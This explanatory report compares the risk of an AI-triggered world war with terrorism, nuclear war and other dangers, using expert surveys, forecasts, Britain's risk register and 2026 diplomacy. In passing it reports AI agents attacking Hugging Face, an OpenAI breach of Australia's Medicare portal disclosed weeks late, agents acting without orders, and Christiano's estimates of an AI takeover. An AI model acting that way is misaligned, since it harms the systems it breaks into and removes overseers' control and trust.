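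The famine estimates also depend on what survivors do. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop. Far fewer people would starve if countries kept trading and rationed their food, and if people ate the grain now fed to animals. But governments facing shortages might ban exports, as several did when food prices rose in 2008.

The dispute over nuclear winter, the cooling that soot would cause, affects forecasts of extinction as well as estimates of death tolls. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters gave a median 0.074% chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and experts gave 0.55%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* identifies uncertainty about nuclear winter as a major reason for disagreement.

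A great-power war would not necessarily become nuclear. In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 5%, and would roughly triple that to about 15% if Russian and American forces fought before 2030. Most experts therefore seem to think that such a war would probably cause fewer than 10 million nuclear deaths. The superforecasters' forecast would rise from 1% to about 3%.

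### What would narrow the estimates

Waiting for more data on world wars would take too long, but forecasters could answer questions that isolate AI's effect. Asking for the chance of war "if AGI arrives by 2030" would not be enough, because AGI may be more likely to arrive early if the great powers are already racing, and their rivalry could cause a war by itself. Williams and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by telling participants to consider only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between countries. Given the same instruction, superforecasters and specialists could estimate how much the risk of a great-power war would change if armed forces stopped using AI to assess threats, or if no country could build superintelligence before 2040.

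Events will also test some of the existing forecasts. The 2024 survey included questions that close in 2026 and 2030, such as whether China will invade Taiwan. Experts and superforecasters gave similar median answers to the Taiwan question, 25% and 19%, so the result will reveal little about which group forecasts better. They differed much more on whether India and Pakistan would have another conflict that killed 500 people in a year, at 20% and 6.5%. Results from many such questions should show which group is more accurate, though someone who is good at predicting border clashes may be no better than others at predicting a world war.

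Near misses are more common than wars and could show AI's effect much sooner. Airlines and regulators learn from thousands of minor incidents each year because pilots report them. By contrast, the near-boarding of the Chinese ship became public only because four people talked to reporters. If armed forces kept records like those in aviation, covering false alarms, mistaken identifications and cancelled operations, analysts could see whether AI was involved in a growing share and how often it caught errors that people had missed. Analysts would also need to know how much each force used AI, because AI's share of mistakes would rise with use even if it were safer than the people it replaced.

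Scientists could narrow the range of estimated deaths by surveying how much flammable material likely target cities contain and measuring how high smoke rises from very large fires. Wildfires in British Columbia in 2017 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. This supports one step in the nuclear winter argument, although forests burn differently from cities.

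## What surveys of experts and the public show

Far more people have ranked the world's dangers than have estimated the probability of a world war. The best-known ranking is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. The Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveyed 1,302 leaders and experts between 12 August and 22 September 2025. About 38% worked in business and 24% in universities, and most of the rest worked in governments, international organisations and civil society. More than half lived in Europe or North America, which have about a seventh of the world's population. Only 6% lived in eastern Asia, which includes China.

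These respondents chose which of 33 risks they thought was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They also rated each risk's likely impact over two years and over ten, from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

| Risk | Picked it as the likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank over two years | Severity rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic confrontation between states | 18% | 1st | 19th |
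| State-based armed conflict | 14% | 5th | 12th |
| Extreme weather | 8% | 4th | 1st |
| Economic downturn | 5% | 11th | 24th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 3% | 6th | 8th |
| Bursting of an asset bubble | 2% | 18th | 27th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28th | 20th |

Terrorism has no separate rank because the World Economic Forum counts it as a kind of state-based armed conflict, along with civil wars, coups and assassinations. The results therefore can't show whether these experts fear terrorism more than war.

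### What the numbers measure

The 14% is the share of respondents who picked armed conflict as the risk most likely to cause a crisis, not the probability they gave it. If every respondent had thought economic confrontation 31% likely to cause a crisis and armed conflict 30% likely, they would all have picked economic confrontation, and armed conflict would have scored zero.

The severity scores are harder to interpret. Respondents ranked nuclear, biological and chemical weapons 28th over two years and pollution 9th. A nuclear war would do much more harm in two years than pollution, so they must have allowed for how unlikely it is. But a scale from 1 to 7 is a poor way to record a small chance of an enormous disaster, because someone who sees a 1% chance of losing 100 million lives has no obvious number to choose.

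A risk can also have a low average score even if a small group is very worried about it. Slightly more respondents picked AI than cyber insecurity as the most likely crisis of 2026, yet AI ranked 24 places lower for severity over two years. If, for example, 90 out of 100 people rate AI at 3 and the other ten rate it at 7, the average is 3.4, so AI ranks below a risk that everyone rates at 4, even though nobody is very worried about that risk.

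AI rises further than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year lists. Respondents may expect the harm to come later, or, as the World Economic Forum suggests, they may already see AI as part of nearer dangers such as armed conflict and disinformation. Environmental risks take the top three places on the ten-year list. If they counted as one risk, AI would be third.

All these answers are more than a year old and predate the war with Iran, the near-boarding of the Chinese ship and the break-in at Hugging Face.

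### Other experts, other lists

The United Nations also surveyed about 1,300 people from 155 countries about 28 risks. They ranked failure to act on climate change as the most important. Large-scale war ranked fourth, up from tenth in 2024, and AI and other frontier technologies ranked 12th, up from 17th, according to Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026). In a separate ranking of how soon each risk might arrive, a global financial crisis rose 12 places, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

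In the UN survey, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year, though not necessarily a third world war. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) explains that they were judging when a significant share of humanity would feel the effects. They answered between 19 February and 24 April 2026, and the war with Iran began on 28 February. Anyone who counted that war as large-scale, and higher oil prices as one of its effects, could reasonably have said that a large-scale war had already arrived.

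A change in rank can also make a small shift in opinion look large. The *UN Global Risk Report* from the first survey ranked war tenth, with an importance score of 32.6, while the fourth-ranked risk scored 35.0. A rise of about 7% in war's score would have moved it up six places.

The insurer AXA got a different order when it surveyed 4,345 experts in May and June 2026. Each expert chose five risks from a list of 20 and ranked them by their potential impact over the next five to ten years. AI and big data rose from fourth to first, followed by climate change, geopolitical instability and cybersecurity. Financial stability was eighth and the wider economy ninth, according to a South Korean news report by 이 (2026), *기후변화보다 AI가 더 위험"…AXA, 세계 10대 미래 위험 발표*. L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026) reports that 89% of the experts work for AXA, and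 that the company changed both the panel and the list this year, so some of AI's rise may come from the new design. Insurance policies usually exclude damage from war, so insurers may also have less reason to think about it.

*Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) reports how American foreign policy specialists rated 30 possible conflicts for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. They judged each conflict's likelihood in 2026 and its impact on American interests. They gave an even chance to a severe crisis over Taiwan, to armed clashes between Russia and NATO, and to a highly disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure. All three were top-tier priorities. The specialists thought a worsening of the war in Sudan was the most likely of the 30, but it was in the second tier because they expected it to affect the United States less.

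This survey doesn't show how AI or climate change ranks against war, because Stares left out broad trends as too hard to judge over a single year. Only about 620 of the roughly 15,000 people who received the survey (4%) replied, and people who expect trouble may have been more willing to reply.

| Survey | When experts answered | AI | War or geopolitical instability | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
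| World Economic Forum, ten-year severity | August–September 2025 | 5th of 33 | 12th | 1st (extreme weather) |
| United Nations, importance | February–April 2026 | 12th of 28 | 4th | 1st |
| AXA, impact over five to ten years | May–June 2026 | 1st of 20 | 3rd | 2nd |

The experts agree about climate change much more than about AI or war. War ranks higher in the later surveys, as one would expect after the attack on Iran, but AI does not follow this pattern. AI's rank seems to depend more on who answered and what else was on the list.

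### Differences between countries

The World Economic Forum also asked more than 11,000 business executives in 116 economies to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Executives in Germany, Kuwait and Vietnam named AI more often than any other threat, while the Forum's global experts ranked it 30th over the same period. In the United States, economic downturn came first and AI fourth. Armed conflict came first in Poland, Latvia and Ukraine, which all border Russia.

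Executives in Taiwan did not rank armed conflict among their top five risks, even though many analysts think the United States and China are most likely to fight there. The executives may think an invasion is unlikely within two years, or they may have lived with the threat for so long that newer problems stand out more.

AXA's results vary by region too. Its European experts still rank geopolitical instability above both climate change and AI. The Spanish public ranked AI only eighth, although 75% said they felt vulnerable to it, compared with 67% of the public worldwide (El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026)). Even more Spaniards, 88%, said they felt vulnerable to climate change.

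### What the public fears

AXA also surveyed 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that climate change came first in every age group and AI rose from seventh to second. The survey ended on 24 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before anyone outside the company knew about the Medicare breach, so neither incident can explain the rise.

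People who worry about AI are not necessarily worried about war. Among those who chose AI as a top risk in AXA's survey, 34% were most concerned about bias, the misuse of data or threats to human rights. Jobs were the next most common concern, chosen by 28% of experts and 30% of the public.

Terrorism looks more important when a survey lists it separately. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about five possible threats to their own country. In the median country, 69% called terrorism a major threat, close to the shares for the global economy (70%) and climate change (67%). False information online came first, at 72%, and infectious diseases last, at 60%. Pew did not ask about AI. The shares are close together partly because respondents could call all five threats major, whereas AXA made its respondents choose.

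Poll results on AI and human survival depend heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2023, 46% of American adults told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. A month later, 61% told Reuters and Ipsos that AI posed a risk to humanity's future. That statement is easier to agree with because it covers harms far short of extinction. Neither question mentioned war, and both polls predate today's AI agents.

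The same problem affects questions about war. According to AXA UK's *The AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), 94% of experts in the UK thought international tensions could lead to a global war. That would be hard to rule out, so the figure doesn't show how many of those experts expect one.

### Where a war set off by AI would be counted

In its chapter on AI, the World Economic Forum describes a scenario in which an automated early-warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack, the other side's AI responds, and a technical error starts a war. But the Forum's list of risks for respondents defined AI risk as harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, without mentioning states or war. Respondents who feared this scenario could have picked AI, armed conflict or nuclear weapons. They could also have picked cyber insecurity if they imagined hackers causing the error by corrupting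 the system's data.

Suppose 12 of 100 respondents thought a war set off by AI was the most likely crisis. If six of them picked armed conflict, three picked AI and three picked nuclear weapons, the published share for AI would include only three of the 12, and readers could not tell that the other nine were also worried about AI.

AI came first in AXA's survey, but most of the people who chose it gave reasons that have nothing to do with armies, so it would be a mistake to cite the result in support of Musk's warning.

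Survey questions about how risks are connected are closer to what Musk claimed. The UN's respondents identified 705 links between risks, the strongest being between geopolitical tension and large-scale war. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) lists what they thought raised geopolitical tension: resource shortages, economic fragmentation, misinformation and weaker international institutions. AI is not on that list, though it can produce misinformation. The article's headline is wrong about the ranking, since war made the biggest jump but came fourth in importance.

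### How past rankings turned out

The experts' clearest failure was on pandemics. The World Economic Forum published its 2020 risk report that January, when doctors in China were already treating patients with the new coronavirus. Its experts ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and left them out of the top ten for likelihood. Severe pandemics are rare, so the likelihood ranking was defensible even though one occurred. The impact ranking is harder to defend, because COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate. A year later, the experts ranked infectious diseases first for impact.

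They had made a similar change after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, ranking infectious diseases second for impact in the 2015 edition. The concern then faded, and it seems to be fading again. Between 2024 and 2026, new pandemics fell from 12th to 20th in the UN's ranking of importance, and other biological risks from 11th to 19th. Yet Britain's MI5 now puts biological weapons first among the ways people could misuse AI.

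Concern about war has followed events in the same way. In January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, war between states was not among the World Economic Forum's ten most severe risks. After the invasion, geopolitical risk overtook both cyber and pandemic risk in AXA's survey (2022). Armed conflict then climbed from eighth to first in the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), where 23% of respondents picked it as the most likely crisis of the year. The Forum wrote that the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan made it nearly impossible not to think about such events.

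Experts have sometimes anticipated crises. The Forum's 2007 report ranked a collapse in asset prices first for impact, a year before the financial crisis. For 2026, the Forum's respondents expected economic confrontation or armed conflict, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz involved both.

The Council on Foreign Relations' forecasts for 2026 also look accurate, but its experts gave at least an even chance to 28 of the 30 conflicts they rated, so almost any that broke out would have looked like a correct prediction. They thought American strikes on Venezuela likely, and by mid-January American forces had seized the country's president, as Eco-Business' *Geoeconomic conflict overshadows climate in WEF risk report* (2026) notes. They gave an even chance to renewed fighting between Iran and Israel and between Afghanistan and Pakistan, and both conflicts broke out in February. A fair test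 would also count the conflicts they warned of that never happened. The Council's *Preventive Priorities Survey* shows that its experts' top concern for 2021 was a crisis over North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the year passed without one.

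## How governments could rank AI against other risks

Governments have to divide money, staff and leaders' attention among dangers before they know which forecasts are right. Some experts would put AI beside nuclear war and pandemics at the top of the list. Others would rank dangers by the harm they have already done, which would put AI much lower.

### The dispute over priority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the best-known case for a high rank, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They reasoned that extinction, unlike a recession, cannot be reversed.

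In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10–20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). By November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Hinton called the prospect terrifying and said he would pass the message on to government leaders.

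Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world. He thinks the chance of this would be about even if companies built AI as fast as they could, though he expects them to go more slowly. As evidence of how fast AI is improving, he cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and does about 40% now, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues for slowing down now so that governments and companies have the security and rules they need to slow down more later.

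Both men's figures cover any way people might lose control of AI, so they don't give the probability that AI will set off a world war. Someone could agree with Christiano that AI should come first and still think Musk's warning about a third world war is wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against relying on such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction by AI has no earlier cases and no established theory to draw on, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that waiting for concrete evidence could mean waiting too long. But governments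 have to set priorities, and they already give little attention to some conceivable threats, such as an alien invasion.

Christiano partly agrees. He said in Toronto that any figure is a subjective opinion. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and a 15% chance within three. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which earns its money from AI chips, called a 10% estimate from Hinton "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026).

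AI forecasts have been unreliable, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but that isn't reassuring, because they seem to have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

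Ranking risks strictly by past harm would also produce odd results. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, yet no government treats nuclear war as a minor concern. Most people who ask for demonstrated harm want some evidence short of a disaster. For nuclear war, that evidence includes Hiroshima, weapons tests and false alarms. There is much less evidence for an AI-triggered war, and the strongest is the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

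### What makes a risk a priority

Governments and researchers mostly use some mixture of six criteria:

- Probability is how likely the event is within a stated period.
- Severity is how much harm it would do.
- Timing covers both how soon the harm could come and how long a remedy takes to prepare.
- Reversibility is how far people could recover.
- Tractability is how much action would reduce the risk.
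- Neglectedness is how little others already spend on it. The first million dollars usually achieves more than the thousandth.

A risk often ranks high on one criterion and low on another. A supervolcano eruption would be extremely severe, but nobody knows how to prevent one. A recession is very likely sooner or later, but most countries recover. An AI-triggered world war would be severe and few people work on preventing one, but its probability is unknown and most remedies are untested.

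The result also depends on which kinds of danger a list is meant to cover. A 2022 law required the American government to assess risks to human civilisation. RAND (2024) did the analysis, which covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It estimated likelihood only where that was feasible. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has five entries, and the one for AI covers only its use in military decisions. Neither list has an entry for ordinary terrorism or recessions, because both are about global catastrophes.

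### How Britain scores its risks

Many governments keep a national risk register, a list of emergencies that officials score on common scales. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 95 risks, including eight sets of linked scenarios.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. Officials first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They then give it a score for likelihood:

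| Score | Chance of happening |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood score reflects the chance of the event happening within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for deliberate attacks, because such threats change faster. For impact, officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and the international order, and base the score on the most severe.

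One of the highest-ranked risks is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has identified yet. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Officials put its likelihood at 5–25%, which scores 4, and rate its impact as 5, or catastrophic. Hospitals and companies can then plan for it, for example by working out how they would cope with prolonged staff absences.

AI has no score of its own in the register, which covers what officials call acute risks, meaning sudden emergencies. When a member of parliament asked how the register dealt with climate tipping points, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that it focuses on emergencies likely within two to five years (Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*). The UK government classes AI and climate change as "chronic" risks and covers them separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The science department's AI risk register includes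 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

A war set off by AI could still be in the main register under another name. One entry is a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies, which a false alarm from an AI system could cause. Officials have to show how chronic risks make each emergency worse, so AI can raise the score of such an entry without being listed as a separate risk.

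The scales suit emergency planning better than they suit a comparison of AI with terrorism. They score attacks by their likelihood over two years, but accidents by their likelihood over five. An attack with a 3% chance over two years therefore scores 3, while an equally likely accident, with about a 7% chance over five years, scores 4. In the 2023 edition, the top impact score covered anything that caused more than 1,000 deaths, so a war that killed 100 million people would score the same as a disaster that killed 2,000. The lowest likelihood score is also broad, covering both a 1 in 600 chance and a 1 in a million chance.

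### An illustration: AI against terrorism

Governments could avoid these broad bands by ranking risks by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that a world war would kill 100 million people and that, without AI, the chance of one is 0.5% a year. If AI raises that chance by half, it adds 0.25 percentage points, and the expected loss from AI is 0.0025 × 100 million = 250,000 lives a year. If AI adds only a hundredth as much, the expected loss is 2,500 lives a year.

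Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025. By the higher figure, an AI-triggered war is about 45 times as important as terrorism, and by the lower one it is less than half as important. The two are equally important if AI adds about 0.0056 percentage points, or roughly 1 chance in 18,000, to the yearly chance of a world war.

Nobody can measure the risk precisely. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a reliable analysis would in principle have to describe every way the present situation could lead to the outcome.

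Forecasts don't settle whether AI ranks above terrorism either. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the experts' median forecast implied about a 0.25% yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought that limits on AI in nuclear command would cut that risk by a fifth. A cut of that size, 0.05 percentage points, would save 50,000 lives a year on average if the catastrophe killed 100 million people. The superforecasters' answers imply a 7% cut in a 0.05% risk, which would save about 3,500. AI therefore ranks above terrorism on the experts' answers but below it on the superforecasters'. These figures cover only one use of AI, so its total effect could be larger.

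The figure for terrorism is also uncertain, because it includes only attacks that happened. If the earlier made-up example were added, a 1 in 500 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 10 million people, terrorism's expected loss would rise to about 26,000 lives a year.

### Deciding without a good number

One reply is to look for robust decisions, measures worth taking whether the risk is high or low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hotline for AI incidents costs $100 million a year and removes 1% of the war risk that AI adds, and that slowing AI development costs $600 billion a year in lost growth and removes half of that risk. The $600 billion is about 0.5% of world output, roughly what the world would lose each year if the growth Georgieva expects from AI arrived a year late.

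| Measure | Cost per life saved if AI adds 0.25 points a year | Cost per life saved if AI adds 0.0025 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | $40,000 | $4 million |
| Slowdown | $4.8 million | $480 million |

American agencies usually consider a safety rule worthwhile if it costs less than about $13 million per life saved. The hotline passes this test in both cases, so a government could build it without settling how dangerous AI is. The slowdown passes only if the risk is high. But the calculation leaves out the danger of an AI takeover, which is Christiano's main reason for wanting a slowdown. It also gives foreign lives the same weight as domestic ones, which governments rarely do.

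Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents. He expects such accidents to become normal because people are adding unpredictable AI agents to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. A country that copes well with them could overtake one that reached AGI first but suffered more damage. In a survey he cites, only one in five companies said they had mature rules for governing AI agents, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But Jackson is mainly concerned with futures between great abundance and catastrophe, and resilience would be much less useful after a nuclear war.

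Another reply appeals to precaution. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that doing something can be as risky as doing nothing. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence can also appeal to precaution, by saying that the United States should not risk China getting there first. Precaution is a better argument for measures that carry few dangers of their own, such as testing models before release.

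Sceptics worry that multiplying probabilities by harms can rank the most far-fetched threats first. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says he will use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives, yet it would be absurd to pay.

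The 18th-century French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that this was about a healthy man's chance of dying on any given day, which nobody worries about. At the lower figure in the illustration, AI adds a chance of 1 in 40,000 a year, so governments following Buffon's rule would ignore it. But over ten years the chance is about 1 in 4,000, which they would have to take seriously. A cut-off must therefore specify a period of time, and any choice of period is somewhat arbitrary.

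The higher figure, 1 in 400 a year, isn't tiny. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 25 times lower. The worry about tiny probabilities is a good reason to doubt unsupported extreme scenarios, but it doesn't show that AI's effect on the risk of war is small.

### Why a single list can mislead

Unlike an asteroid, AI can affect almost every other risk on a list, including the chance of a recession or a terrorist attack. Ranking AI only as a separate risk can therefore hide much of its importance, but counting the same effects under both AI and the other risks would exaggerate it.

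Kempkey and colleagues suggest concentrating on causes that several dangers share. They identify five: poor information, less time for decisions, great powers' fear of one another, the spread of AI capabilities and the weakening of international norms. Addressing any of them could reduce more than one risk.

Kempkey and colleagues also think that smaller wars could make loss of control over AI more likely. A losing army might use an AI system before anyone has tested it properly, and a government weakened by years of fighting might let AI do the work of officials it no longer has. They call this the most speculative part of their argument. They also warn that the same spread of AI drives several of their pathways, so adding the pathways together could count that spread more than once.

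Some measures work against several dangers. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A similar line between Washington and Beijing could help after an AI break-in, a terrorist attack or an unannounced missile test, but only if both sides answered it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

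Better cyber defence protects banks and water supplies as well as military networks, whether the attacker is a government, a criminal or an AI agent acting without orders. Biosecurity measures such as disease monitoring and rapid vaccine production help against natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and terrorist attacks. If scientists could trace where an outbreak began, they might also stop a government from wrongly blaming a rival.

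Britain already bases much of its planning on consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and large numbers of casualties. But no stockpile would reassure a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to dominate it permanently, so that danger needs a separate remedy.

### What governments did in 2026

The United States and China began high-level talks on AI's dangers in 2023 but made slow progress. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration showed little interest at first. Both governments changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them.

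In September Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The name covers AI in general, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Scott Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November. The leaders met again that month and discussed human control of military AI, but issued no joint text on it.

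An AI incident channel is useful only if governments have incidents to report through it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would each first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows why mandatory reporting matters. The company told Australia more than four weeks after documenting the breach internally, and if the portal had been Chinese, Washington might have had nothing to report to Beijing during that time. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

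France took a broader approach. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together to launch the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with four civil society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). France is the only one of the six countries with nuclear weapons. The signatories promised independent testing for misuse and loss of control, early warning of serious incidents and ways to shut models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Bessent attended, but the United States was not listed as a signatory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French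 announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

The UN has the widest membership but the least power to act quickly. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked its members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety measures and a testing system (HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). He leaves office at the end of the year, so his successor would have to persuade the United States, which so far relies on a voluntary code of conduct for its companies.

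Two days earlier, governments meeting in Geneva had given experts two years to draw up an international agreement on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026 and that 163 states had called for negotiations. But the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the governments agreed to "develop" an agreement instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

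These steps mostly address accidents, misuse and weapons that act on their own. None of them limits the race to build superintelligence, the main worry of people who fear a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking such a race and to improve AI safety, both on its own and with other countries. A country can work on safety on its own without waiting for a treaty.

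### What governments spend

Spending is another sign of priority, but the figures are hard to compare. Counter-terrorism budgets include police patrols, climate budgets include railways, and AI companies don't publish everything they spend on safety. The Stimson Center, a research group in Washington, estimated that the United States spent $2.8 trillion on counter-terrorism between 2002 and 2017, including the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

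Britain allows a closer comparison because it has one of the world's largest government bodies for testing AI, the AI Security Institute. The institute's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. The government was spending more than £1 billion a year on counter-terrorism policing, about £1.3 billion on flood defences in England and about £60 billion on defence.

A laboratory that tests software costs much less than a police force or a flood wall, so the gap does not prove that Britain neglects AI. Some defence spending also reduces the risk of war from any cause. But another £10 million would increase the institute's budget by about 15% and the counter-terrorism policing budget by less than 1%. Even someone who ranks terrorism above AI could therefore think the next £10 million would do more good at the institute.
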